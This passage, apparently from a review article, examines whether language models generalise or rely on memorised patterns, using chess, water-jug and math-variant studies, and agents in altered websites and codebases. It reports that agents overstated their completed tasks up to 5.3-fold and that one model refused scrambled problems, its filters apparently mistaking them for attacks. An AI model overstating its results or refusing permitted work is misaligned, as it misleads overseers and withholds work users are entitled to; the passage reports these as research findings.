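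The models also gave each move in a second notation. Pleiss and colleagues use the scores from that notation, which differ slightly from the main scores, to separate illegal moves from legal but bad ones.

| Model | Illegal moves: familiar, near, random | Average loss on legal moves: familiar, near, random |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8%, 82.4%, 95.8% | 54, 394, 749 |
| GPT-4o | 14.4%, 28.0%, 67.6% | 36, 325, 535 |
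| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0%, 21.0%, 65.0% | 26, 292, 537 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0.0%, 0.0%, 12.4% | 9, 70, 186 |

Without substantial reasoning, no GPT model chose better legal moves in random positions than a program that picks them at random. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that the models depend on patterns from familiar positions and don't reliably apply the rules elsewhere. They consider the illegal moves their strongest evidence, because the rules are the same in every position.

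The 500 near positions were new, at least to the database, and GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made no illegal moves in any of them. A model that could only recall positions could not have done that, although the near positions still look like ordinary chess.

### Unfamiliar positions or harder ones

Random positions may be harder than familiar ones, as well as less familiar. Leela Chess Zero, a specialised chess program that combines a neural network with search, had an average loss of 3.91 in its best set of positions and 53.73 in its worst. If those are the familiar and random sets, its loss rose about 14-fold, compared with about 25-fold for GPT-5 with moderate reasoning. On that measure, a strong engine has a "generalisation gap" too, though its moves were far better than GPT-5's throughout. That gap doesn't prove that the random positions are harder, because Leela Chess Zero also learned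 from normal games and may also rely on familiar patterns.

The program made no illegal moves because, like most chess engines, it chooses from a list of legal moves that ordinary software generates. Its legal play is therefore not evidence of what it had learned.

Most of the illegal moves on random boards, from 57% to 97% depending on the model, came in positions where the player to move was in check, meaning that the king was under attack and the player had to deal with the attack at once. The player was in check in 54% of the random positions but only 0.4% of the familiar ones, or two out of 500. A model could therefore ignore checks completely and rarely make an illegal move in the familiar set as a result.

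In one example, White is in check but has a pawn about to become a queen. GPT-3.5 promoted the pawn and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning moved a knight, but both moves were illegal because they left White in check. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 answered the check with a legal move, but the move let Black stop the pawn and lost almost the maximum of 1,000 centipawns. Moving the king would have kept White's advantage.

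With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves in 21.9% of the random positions where it was in check and in 0.9% of the others, or about two positions out of 230. The other models made more illegal moves in random positions even without check. For example, GPT-4o's rate rose from 32.7% in near positions to 51.7% in random ones. So unfamiliarity seems to matter for models that answer quickly, while GPT-5's remaining problem was almost entirely with check. GPT-5 still failed to apply a basic rule, and ordinary openings would not have revealed this.

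The 1,024-token limit that Pleiss and colleagues set on Claude's answers also complicates its results. Claude reached the limit in 200 of the 500 random positions but in none of the familiar ones. Each time, it had broken the instructions by starting to reason in ordinary text instead of giving the move in the required format. This happened mostly in the positions where working out the move would have been most useful. Excluding these answers lowers Claude's rate of illegal moves in random positions from 72.0% to 54.3%.

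Nobody has given the same positions to people. Chase and Simon's master lost nearly all his recall advantage on random boards, so human experts would probably also choose worse moves there, at least when rushed. Pleiss and colleagues argue that people would still follow the rules. They cite a study in which experts and novices looked for checks on boards that showed letters instead of the usual piece symbols. Both groups were slower with the letters but made errors less than 1% of the time. However, that study changed only the symbols, not the arrangement of the pieces, and its participants saw a board, whereas the language models had to reconstruct one from a line of text. Giving people the same line of text would make the comparison fair and show how much of the models' difficulty comes from reading the position.

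Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and describe their findings as an association. They suggest giving models all the legal moves, which would separate knowing the rules from choosing well. They also suggest using rare positions that match common ones in material and number of legal moves, which would make the sets more equal in difficulty.

### What reasoning changes

Reasoning reduced GPT-5's average loss in random positions by 64.69%, which works out to a drop from about 846 centipawns to 299. In familiar positions it reduced the loss by 77.24%, from about 51 centipawns to 12. The improvement in random positions was therefore larger in absolute terms, at about 547 centipawns against 40, but smaller in relative terms. Both measures are reasonable. Centipawns are what matter to a player, but the loss in familiar positions was so low to begin with that only a relative measure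 could show a large improvement there.

Written reasoning produced its largest relative gain, 85.3%, in the near positions, which had never occurred in the database. Pleiss and colleagues emphasise the relative gain and suggest that written reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation, but if it mainly helped GPT-5 use what it had memorised, the familiar positions should have gained the most.

They also report that 1,000 tokens of reasoning produced a relative gain of 22.54% in familiar positions but only 3.82% in random ones. These figures are just the total percentage gain divided by the number of tokens, in thousands:

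$$\frac{77.24\%}{3.43} \approx 22.5\%, \qquad \frac{64.69\%}{16.95} \approx 3.8\%.$$

A relative gain can't exceed 100%, so even perfect play after 16,950 tokens would have scored only 5.9% per 1,000 tokens. In absolute terms, each 1,000 tokens saved about 32 centipawns in random positions and 12 in familiar ones. The relative measure makes reasoning look less useful in random positions largely because GPT-5 used more tokens there.

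GPT-5 used about five times as many tokens on random positions as on familiar ones. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that this is a sign of inefficiency, but it may not be, because Campitelli and Gobet's human experts also searched much more when positions were complex.

The same problem affects the conclusion that progress has slowed. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the average loss in random positions fell by only 5.73%, but GPT-5 was using minimal reasoning. With moderate reasoning, its loss was about two thirds lower than GPT-4o's. A forecast based on the smaller figure would have missed the gains from reasoning, which was the main way models were improving.

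### Later models

The newest model in the random-position test came out in February 2026, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with later models. Results from full games show that chess ability has continued to depend heavily on reasoning. In *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), reasoning models won an average of 45.4% of their games against an opponent that moved at random, while models without reasoning won 0.7%, although all of them could ask for a list of legal moves. The figures are low partly because models broke the test's format, which ended 71.9% of the games for models without reasoning.

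In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), ten models from early 2026 played one another. Stockfish rated most games as roughly level early on, and the stronger models pulled ahead in the middle. This could be because all the models knew the openings and differed in what they could do afterwards, but the pattern would probably appear even if no model had memorised anything, since small differences in skill add up over a game.

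GPT-6 Astra is a much more recent model. *RetroChessBench* (Pricope, 2026) cites ratings for it in ordinary chess of 1531 with high reasoning and 1745 with the highest setting. Pricope gave it a less common task, retrograde analysis, in which the solver works out how a position came about. The rules are the same as in a normal game, but the solver must reason backwards and often has to show that no other history is possible.

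On 12 such problems, with two attempts at each, GPT-6 Astra failed to give the correct final answer in 22 of 24 attempts without tools and in 18 of 24 when it could run code. In one problem, it had to construct a game that reached a given position after exactly 45 single moves. It built a valid game of 47 and declared 45 impossible because a black pawn on a certain square would block a bishop's path. It had assumed that the pawn would block the bishop in every solution, as it did in its own. In the published solution, the bishop passes through that square before the pawn gets there.

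Pricope suggests that the model has seen few worked explanations of retrograde analysis, which would make this a failure of transfer from ordinary chess and from mathematics. The evidence for that is limited. Pricope chose most of the problems partly because the model failed them, and some of those failures count in the final score. The problems are compositions meant to be difficult, and there are no human results for comparison. The results do show that knowing the rules and calculating well enough to play a decent game are not enough for every task that uses the same rules.

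### Evidence from inside networks

Behaviour alone often fits both explanations, so researchers also examine the computations that produce it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reviews this work, called mechanistic interpretability. One of the paper's main examples is "grokking", in which a network first memorises its training examples and then, after much more training, abruptly becomes able to solve new ones. The network usually becomes simpler at the same time, as if it had replaced a long list of answers with a method.

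Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out such a method in 2023, in a small network that learned modular addition. This is the arithmetic of a clock, where the numbers start again at zero after reaching a limit $p$. The network represented each number as an angle around a circle, so that adding two numbers became combining two rotations. It did so with standard identities such as

$$\cos(\omega(a+b)) = \cos(\omega a)\cos(\omega b) - \sin(\omega a)\sin(\omega b),$$

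where $a$ and $b$ are the numbers and $\omega$ is a multiple of $2\pi/p$. It then favoured the answer $c$ for which $\cos(\omega(a+b-c))$ was largest, over several values of $\omega$ at once. A table of memorised sums could give the same answers to the training problems, but it would have nothing to say about a new pair of numbers. Here the researchers could see why the new answers were right.

Chess networks are harder to analyse, but Erik Jenner and colleagues found something comparable in 2024 when they studied Leela Chess Zero's network without its usual search. While the network was choosing a move, its internal activity contained information about the move it would choose two turns later. A simple program could predict that later move from this activity with 92% accuracy in positions where the network identified a single best line. Disturbing the activity for the relevant squares worsened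 the network's choice of immediate move more than disturbing other squares did, so the network was using the information, at least in those positions.

This finding complicates the description of Ruoss and colleagues' networks as playing without search. They run no separate search program, but a network can do some look-ahead within a single pass through its layers. Ruoss and colleagues found that deeper networks generally solved more puzzles than shallower ones with the same number of parameters, up to about 16 layers. The extra layers may have allowed more steps of look-ahead, or they may have let the networks recognise more complicated patterns.

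Beckmann and Queloz argue that a single model combines general methods of this kind with memorised facts and rules of thumb. Like human experts, a network may look ahead in a sharp middlegame and rely on a stored response in the opening. Jenner and colleagues did not look for look-ahead on random boards, so finding it in one set of positions doesn't establish that the network uses it there.

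## Problems that look familiar but need a different solution

A problem can look familiar but need a different solution. A solver who relies on recognition may then match it to a stored pattern that leads to a particular wrong answer, and that answer often shows how the solver reached it. Random chess positions differ because they look strange, so a player who relies on recognition finds little to match.

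### Four kinds of target problem

People often fail to notice that an old solution fits a new problem, as with the two versions of the Tower of Hanoi. But in one experiment in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer* (Holyoak and Koh, 1987), many people used an earlier problem to solve a new one without a hint, even several days later. Another experiment varied the kind of similarity between the problems. Holyoak and Koh proposed that every feature the problems share adds to the activation of the earlier one in memory. According to Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), people can transfer a solution spontaneously if the problems have at least one salient surface similarity. Surface features therefore help determine which old solution comes to mind, although only the structure determines whether it will work.

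Crossing the two kinds of similarity gives four kinds of target problem.

| | Same structure as a known problem | Different structure |
|---|---|---|
| Similar surface | A repeat with new details: recognition and reasoning both succeed | A look-alike: recognition supplies the old solution, which fails, while reasoning can succeed |
| Different surface | A disguised problem: recognition may find no match, while reasoning can succeed | An unrelated problem: recognition has little to offer, and reasoning succeeds if the problem isn't too hard |

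Problems that look familiar but need a different solution are more informative than repeated, disguised or unrelated problems. Recognition and reasoning should produce different answers to them, so even a wrong answer is useful evidence. Success on a repeated problem reveals almost nothing about how the solver works. A disguised problem, such as the renamed Django project, exposes a solver that depends on wording, but a solver with enough stored patterns may still find a match. Failure on an unrelated problem could mean only that the problem is hard.

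### Water jugs

The psychologist Abraham Luchins ran the classic experiment with look-alikes in 1942. Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022) gives one of the problems. A person has jugs that hold 21, 127 and 3 units of water and must measure out 100. The solution is to fill the largest jug, then pour from it into the 21-unit jug once and the 3-unit jug twice:

$$127 - 21 - 3 - 3 = 100.$$

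Several more problems with the same solution follow. Then the person gets jugs of 28, 76 and 3 units and has to measure 25. The practised method gives 76 − 28 − 3 − 3 = 42 instead of 25. The person only has to fill the 28-unit jug and pour off 3 units.

*The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013) reports that many people who had worked through a set of introductory problems then said that a similar-looking problem had no solution. A control group that had skipped the introductory problems solved it easily. This is the Einstellung effect, named after a German word for a mental set, and it is a clear case of negative transfer. The problem only required subtracting 3 from 28, which the people who failed could certainly do. Their failure shows that practice had got in the way, but without the control group it would have looked like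 a lack of ability.

Other problems in the series allow both methods. With jugs of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20, the long method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but so does 23 − 3. A person who uses the long method gets the right answer but overlooks the shorter method, and a benchmark that grades only final answers would not detect this.

The effect is hard to overcome. Crooks and McNeil (2009) found in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task* that more practice on the introductory problems made later performance worse. Luchins and Edith Luchins wrote in 1950 that attempts to prevent the effect had mostly failed, in a passage quoted by Psychology Software Tools, which makes software for experiments. Thinking aloud doesn't seem to help either. Blech, Gaschler and Bilalić (2020) found in *Why do people fail to see simple solutions?* that the effect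 was equally large in people who put their thoughts into words as they worked. Language models also write out their reasoning, but the writing is part of how they solve the problem, so the same may not hold for them.

### Where chess players look

Merim Bilalić and colleagues built chess problems on the same principle. They asked experts for the fastest checkmate in a position that contained a familiar mate in five moves and a less familiar one in three. The experts found the longer mate and missed the shorter one. They said they were looking for something better, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the solution they had already found. When the researchers altered the position to remove the familiar mate, other experts found the short one. In related problems, the presence of a familiar solution made players perform like players three standard deviations weaker.

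Sheridan and Reingold tracked the eyes of 17 experts and 17 unrated club players on four chess positions. Each position seemed to offer a well-known checkmate in one corner, but a defending piece prevented it, and the best move was elsewhere. On average, the experts looked at that corner within 0.4 seconds and the club players within 0.7.

In one position, the familiar move was good but not the best, and eight of the 17 experts and eight of the 17 club players chose it. The players who chose it kept looking at the corner until they decided, whereas the experts who found the best move gradually looked away. In the other three positions the familiar move was a blunder, and every expert avoided it. By calculating, the experts evidently noticed when a familiar move lost material, but they often failed to notice when it was merely second best. This contrast rests on only one position where the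 familiar move was second best, which the players always saw first.

*Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (Mars, 2026) makes the stronger claim that experts do worse than novices on problems that resemble their own field but work differently. Mars expects AI systems that pass each request to a specialised component to have the same weakness. In Sheridan and Reingold's look-alike positions, the experts were no more likely than the club players to choose the familiar move, and they played better overall. But these were all chess problems, so they don't test what happens when experts leave their field, and Mars offers no new data on that.

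### Changing the method a problem needs

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, created a similar test for language models. They took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection from American high-school competitions, and had 12 doctoral students write two variants of each. The simple variant has a different answer but can be solved by the same method. The hard variant needs a different method, although the wording changes as little as possible. The hard variants still closely resemble their originals, since a program that searched for each variant's original by text similarity nearly always ranked the right one first, for both hard and simple variants.

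In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, three are picked at random, and the task is to find the probability that those three are in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to pick three people and 10 consecutive groups, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three give presentations in a set order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter therefore has to be in the middle, which allows only 20 of 720 ordered choices, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the three must be sitting consecutively, which is true but not enough, and answered 1/12.

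Huang and colleagues tested 18 models without tools. The table gives the accuracy of six of them.

| Model | Original | Simple variant | Hard variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

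MetaMath-13B is an example of a model recalling particular problems. It solved 32.3% of the original problems from MATH's training set but only 5.2% of those from the test set, and simple changes to the training problems removed most of its success on them. By contrast, o1-mini did as well on the simple variants as on the originals, so it had clearly learned methods that worked with new numbers.

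It is less clear whether o1-mini could tell when a method no longer applied. Huang and colleagues read 20 of its errors on hard variants and attributed 40% to memorised techniques or assumptions that no longer fitted. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet the figure was 25%. If the 40% holds for all 60 of o1-mini's failures on hard variants, about 24 came from misapplied techniques or assumptions and 36 from something else. It failed only 14 simple variants, so the hard variants must also have been harder in the ordinary sense. For 15 of the 18 models, less than 10% of errors repeated the original problem's answer outright.

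Huang and colleagues also came close to repeating Luchins's experiment by showing models the original problem and its solution just before the variant. The example helped nearly all the models with the simple variants. On the hard variants, large models solved many problems they had previously failed but failed many they had previously solved, and most models gained less than five points overall. Some of these reversals are probably due to chance, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the seating problem in only half of 20 attempts, so the results of two runs would often differ even without the example.

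The scores in the table are out of date, as models now solve almost all of the original problems. In January 2026 the evaluation company Vals AI listed Gemini 3 Pro at 96.4% on *MATH 500*, a selection of 500 problems from MATH, and it has since archived the test. Huang and colleagues' leaderboard adds models from early 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but nobody appears to have published hard-variant scores for today's leading models. The nearest substitute is *RIDE* (2025), which rewrites competition problems to make them harder. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking both did worse on the rewritten problems, and the models tested lost an average of 21.73% of their original scores. Because the rewriting was meant to increase difficulty, scores would be expected to drop however the models solve problems.

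### Same method, new answer

Other tests keep the method but change the details enough to alter the answer. In knights-and-knaves puzzles, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that both of them are knights. Ann must be the knight and Bob the knave. If Bob says instead that at least one of them is a knight, Bob must be the knight and Ann the knave. Checking the possibilities solves both puzzles, but an answer memorised from the first would be wrong about both people in the second.

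Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on such puzzles, so they knew which ones the models had practised. They then altered the practised puzzles and computed a memorisation score:

$$\text{score} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{share of solved puzzles still solved after the change}).$$

The score reached about 50% on training puzzles with eight people. Chance alone would give an expected score of at most 25%, because a model that solves each version of a puzzle independently with probability $p$ has an expected score of $p(1-p)$. The observed score is well above that, so the models had memorised many of the puzzles.

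The models had also learned to reason. As training went on, they memorised more puzzles, but they failed a smaller share of the puzzles they had solved once those puzzles were changed. Practice on puzzles with one number of people generally improved accuracy on puzzles with other numbers. Changing a statement hurt accuracy more than most kinds of rewording did. The exception was swapping the roles so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth, which kept the logic the same but reduced accuracy almost to zero.

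In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) made both kinds of change to 1,051 problems from the Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates. One set of variants only renames the variables, sometimes misleadingly. The other keeps the plan of the solution but changes the setting and the answer, as Judd's dart experiment did by making the water shallower. In one original problem, the solver must find the proportions of a buoy, a cylinder with a cone at each end, that give the greatest volume for a fixed surface area. In the variant, the buoy has only one cone. The same steps still work, but they lead to a cubic equation with no neat solution.

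Renaming lowered accuracy by less than six percentage points for each of the 18 models. Rewriting lowered accuracy from 78.4% to 63.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 51.5% to 38.6% for o3. In a smaller test of 76 problems, the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy fell from 56.6% to 32.9%.

Hao and colleagues also report that the median model failed 40% of the renamed problems whose originals it had solved. Total accuracy barely changed, so the models must have solved almost as many renamed problems whose originals they had failed. Most of the 40% is therefore run-to-run variation. On the rewritten problems, by contrast, DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from right to wrong on 24 problems and from wrong to right on only six.

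### Scrambled text and unfamiliar notation

A tester can also keep the problem the same but make its text look very strange. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applies 13 reversible changes to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, such as reversing the order of the words or interleaving them with the words of another problem. For almost every change, the prompt includes instructions for undoing it. This makes the test easier than one with a real disguise, because the model doesn't have to detect the change itself.

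Scores fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 53% for the small open-weight model Nemotron-7B. All the models handled redefined words fairly well, such as "most" used to mean "least", so the earlier failure on puzzles with lying knights was not a permanent limit of language models. Gemini scored 99% on AIME 2024 when the text ran back and forth across a grid and 65% when it ran up and down. The mathematics was identical, so Gemini probably had trouble reading the grid.

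*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested models on logical proofs in a minimal notation whose rules fit in a short prompt. A program checks each step, ignores small errors of form and marks the first real error. Leading models often had a good proof strategy but made mistakes in individual steps. On one proof-writing task, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%, DeepSeek 3.1 49% and GPT-4.1 35%, although all three score between 87% and 92% on MATH 500.

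The weaker scores may reflect a failure of near transfer, since the logic is familiar and only the notation is new, or they may reflect the greater difficulty of writing a complete proof than giving a final answer. Testing the same models on the same proofs in a notation they know well would separate the two explanations. Unfamiliar notation can't be the only problem, because models wrote invalid steps in their proofs that they correctly rejected when they saw the same steps in isolation.

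### How much one success should change a belief

Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a model has a general skill and that it relies on a large store of patterns. Bayes' rule says how the odds should change after a success:

$$\frac{P(\text{skill} \mid \text{success})}{P(\text{patterns} \mid \text{success})} = \frac{P(\text{skill})}{P(\text{patterns})} \times \frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{skill})}{P(\text{success} \mid \text{patterns})}.$$

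Suppose a model with the skill solves a reworded problem 95% of the time, and a model with only the patterns solves it 85% of the time. Starting from even odds that a model has the skill, a success raises the odds to 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12, which is a 53% probability. For a problem whose structure has changed, suppose the rates are 80% and 20%. A success then raises the odds to 4, which is an 80% probability. These rates are illustrative, but the table shows that success on the second kind of problem is much stronger evidence of skill.

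| Result, starting from even odds | Chance with the skill | Chance with patterns only | Probability of skill afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the reworded problem | 0.95 | 0.85 | 53% |
| Fails the reworded problem | 0.05 | 0.15 | 25% |
| Solves the changed problem | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80% |
| Fails the changed problem | 0.20 | 0.80 | 20% |

It would take about 13 independent successes on reworded problems to provide as much evidence as one success on a structurally changed problem, and rewordings of a single problem are not independent. Failure on a reworded problem is much more informative than success. MetaMath-13B's collapse on simple variants is therefore strong evidence of recall, while o1-mini's steady score on them is weak evidence about whether it can choose a new method.

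The calculation treats skill and patterns as the only two possibilities. With success rates of 80% for skill and 20% for patterns, six successes in ten attempts would put the probability of skill at 94%, and 145 successes on 279 problems (52%) would make skill nearly certain. A model like the fine-tuned puzzle-solvers, which had memorised some puzzles and could reason through others, fits neither description. For such a model, it makes more sense to estimate the share of problems it can solve without a stored pattern.

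### When an altered problem misleads

A changed problem may be harder than the original. Suppose the extra difficulty lowers the success rates to 50% with the skill and 10% without it. Success is still good evidence of the skill, raising its probability from 50% to 83%, but failure now lowers it only to 36%, instead of the 20% it would have been without the extra difficulty.

To control for difficulty, Hao and colleagues had a language model compare each original problem with its rewritten version. They gave it both solutions but did not tell it which problem was the original or how any model had scored. It rated 537 of the 1,051 pairs equally difficult. On those pairs, average accuracy fell from 21.5% to 18.1%, a relative drop of 16%. On all pairs, it fell from 28.3% to 18.3%, a relative drop of 35%. Difficulty therefore explains much of the drop but probably not all of it, since even on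 the equally difficult pairs, rewriting lowered accuracy more than any kind of renaming. However, a language model's difficulty ratings are only a rough guide. Luchins had a better control group, people who had never practised the old method. AI researchers can do the same by training two copies of a model, only one of them on the original problems, and testing both on the altered ones.

When some problems are ambiguous, failure is weaker evidence that a solver lacks skill. If a quarter of the changed problems are so unclear that no solver gives the expected answer, the success rates fall from 80% and 20% to 60% and 15%. Success still raises the probability of skill to 80%, because the ratio between the two rates is the same, but failure lowers it only to 32%. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) includes an altered item only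 if it passes a check suited to the type of change. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) had people review every problem template that Claude Opus 4.8 answered incorrectly. One question asked how much more likely one dice result was than another, which could mean a ratio or a difference, so they added "expressed as percentage points". Such a review can still miss a faulty problem if the model happens to give the expected answer.

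An awkward format can make a capable model look incapable. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 52% on the scrambled AIME problems, almost as much as Nemotron-7B's, but mainly because it refused to process many of the prompts. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attack. They report refusals separately from wrong answers, as every tester should at a minimum. They also count answers that reach the length limit as failures, so a model may fail because it used thousands of words to unscramble the text and had too few left for the mathematics. A tester could ask the model to write out the restored problem first, then compare its success on correctly restored problems with its success on the originals.

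People fail altered problems too, as the water jugs and the chess positions show. The 80% success rate for a solver with the skill is a guess, but testers could measure it by giving the same problems to people who demonstrably have the skill. *Investigating Human--AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) uses a similar design, in which people and models solve the same puzzles, including Sudoku and Minesweeper grids that the researchers have reflected or marked with irrelevant highlighting. If people's success rate falls as much as a model's after such a change, the model's drop is no reason to conclude that it lacks a skill that people have.

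Published variants lose their value once developers train on them, even by accident. If training raises the pattern-store's chance of solving a changed problem from 20% to 70%, success raises the probability that a model has the skill only to 53%, no further than success on a reworded problem did. Enevoldsen and colleagues wrote templates that can generate millions of new versions, which prevents a model from recalling a particular answer. But a model that has practised on thousands of versions needs only near transfer to solve another. Testers also need new problems that require a different method and are kept private until the test. They can then compare a model's scores on these problems with its scores on published ones of similar difficulty. A much higher score on the published problems would suggest that the model had seen them, or similar ones, in training.

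## Agents in altered environments

A tester can alter only the wording and the solution of a single question. An agent takes many steps in an environment that responds to it, so the tester can alter much more while keeping the request the same. If an agent handles returns for an online shop, the tester could rename the shop's files and database fields, or split the refund tool into two. They could change the rules of interaction so that every click needs a second one to confirm it, or change the state of the environment, for example by marking half of an order as already returned. They could also ask for 50 returns instead of one.

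Renaming files is a surface perturbation, because the same actions still work. Even a small change to the tools, rules or state can make different actions necessary. A longer task can lower an agent's score even if it requires no new skill. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't undo its mistakes, it will finish a 10-step task about 90% of the time and a 100-step task about 37% of the time.

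Agents can often undo mistakes, though, because they can see what their actions did. An agent that clicks a button and gets the same page back can tell that something went wrong. An agent's score in an altered environment depends both on whether its usual response still works and on whether it adjusts when that response fails.

### Websites with new rules

*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents ten working websites with 149 tasks, such as filling in forms and filtering search results, and six altered versions of each site. At each step, an agent received a picture of the page, the page's code and a record of its earlier actions. It could take up to 100 steps. The researchers tested eight models from 2025, along with computer science graduate students. The score is the share of milestones reached, such as opening the right page, so an agent can get partial credit for unfinished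 tasks.

| Version of the site | Average score, agents | Average steps, agents | Average steps, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 54.3% | 62 | 7.0 |
| Hidden and decoy elements in the page's code | 49.8% | 64 | 7.0 |
| Text and buttons resized, rotated or moved | 45.8% | 64 | 7.0 |
| Actions fail at random | 46.1% | 67 | 10.3 |
| Pop-ups interrupt | 43.0% | 73 | 9.7 |
| Double-click needed, with a notice | 31.3% | 87 | 7.8 |
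| Double-click needed, no notice | 26.2% | 91 | 7.7 |

The double-click rule hurt performance by far the most. On sites with this rule, some single clicks only selected an item, and the agent had to double-click to activate it. As in Luchins's water jug problems, the situation looked familiar but the practised response no longer worked.

The notice described the rule but raised the average score by only five points, so working out the rule unaided can't have been the main difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about ten points higher with the notice, while GLM-4.6V scored almost the same. Bai and colleagues conclude that agents rely on learned habits and fail to adapt even after repeated attempts. But the agents averaged about 90 steps on these sites, so many runs probably ended at the 100-step limit, and some of those agents might have adapted with more steps.

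The students reached every milestone on every version. This shows that the tasks remained easy for people, but not that people adapt better to new rules, because anyone who has opened a folder on a desktop computer already knows to try a double-click. When 35% of actions failed at random, the students' average rose from 7.0 steps to 10.3. They probably just repeated each failed action, which would take about 10.8 steps (7.0/0.65). The agents took 62 steps even on the unaltered sites, so they were already struggling without the changes.

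They were also poor judges of their own success. In the worst case, agents reported completing 5.3 times as many tasks as they had.

In *Running the Gauntlet*, Vysotskyi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested agents on less familiar software, including a video editor and a circuit designer. The best agent succeeded on 19.1% of the tasks, compared with over 80% for people without expertise. Either unfamiliarity or weak vision could explain this gap, because the tasks also require following events over time and reasoning about three-dimensional objects, and they have no counterparts in familiar software. StressWeb avoids this problem by using the same tasks on altered and unaltered sites.

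### Code that behaves identically

When Chen and colleagues disguised the Django project, their agent's repair took 217 actions instead of 37. *A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of what is typical. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues selected 54 repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro and produced 20 variants of the code for each. For every variant, a program chose three of 14 kinds of change at random. Some are changes a programmer might make anyway, such as swapping the two branches of an "if" statement. Others add decoys, such as an unused piece of text containing a word from the bug report, so that it turns up when the agent searches for that word. None of the 14 kinds of change altered the result of any of the nearly 43,000 automatic tests in three projects.

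Mahmud and colleagues tested four models in two scaffolds on two benchmarks, giving 16 combinations. Each agent attempted each original task 20 times and each of its 20 variants once, for a total of more than 17,000 runs. The pass rate was lower on the variants in 13 combinations, but the drop was statistically significant in only six.

The largest fall in pass rate was 6.7 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-Bench Pro in mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold. Three of the 26 tasks accounted for about two thirds of the fall. The pass rate must have dropped by nearly 40 points on average on those three tasks, and by two or three points on the other 23. The average fall is therefore a poor predictor of the change on any particular task.

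Altering the code also raised the cost of successful runs on SWE-bench Verified in all eight combinations, by 4.0% to 22.9%. On SWE-Bench Pro, the cost rose by 8.8% to 12.6% in the OpenCode scaffold but hardly changed in mini-SWE-agent. The increase was much larger in the Django example, where the disguise also covered file and folder names.

The higher costs are consistent with agents depending on familiar code. But the altered code is also longer and clumsier, and every token an agent reads adds to the cost. Human programmers would probably slow down too, although nobody has timed them on these variants.

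Step counts alone can mislead about how difficult a task is. On the altered SWE-bench Verified tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent took 19.8% fewer steps, but it wrote more than twice as much at each step, and its total cost rose slightly.

Sometimes an agent noticed the alterations. In one run, MiniMax M2.5 found them in the project's change history and reversed them before repairing the bug. That was sensible, but the run no longer tested work on altered code. Mahmud and colleagues limited the number of decoys because agents often reversed the changes when there were too many.

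### One edit at a time

Company software usually changes gradually. In *The World Won't Stay Still*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) imitated this with an online shop that gave agents 51 tools. A program changed the shop in three stages. First it added a feature, such as payment by instalments, with the tools to support it. Then it added shortcuts, such as a tool that fetches a customer's purchase history directly. Finally, it removed some tools. Li and colleagues repeated this 50 times with different changes. The agents dealt with simulated customers whose requests had several parts, and each agent's score was the share of parts it completed.

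| Model | Original shop | Feature added | Shortcuts added | Tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

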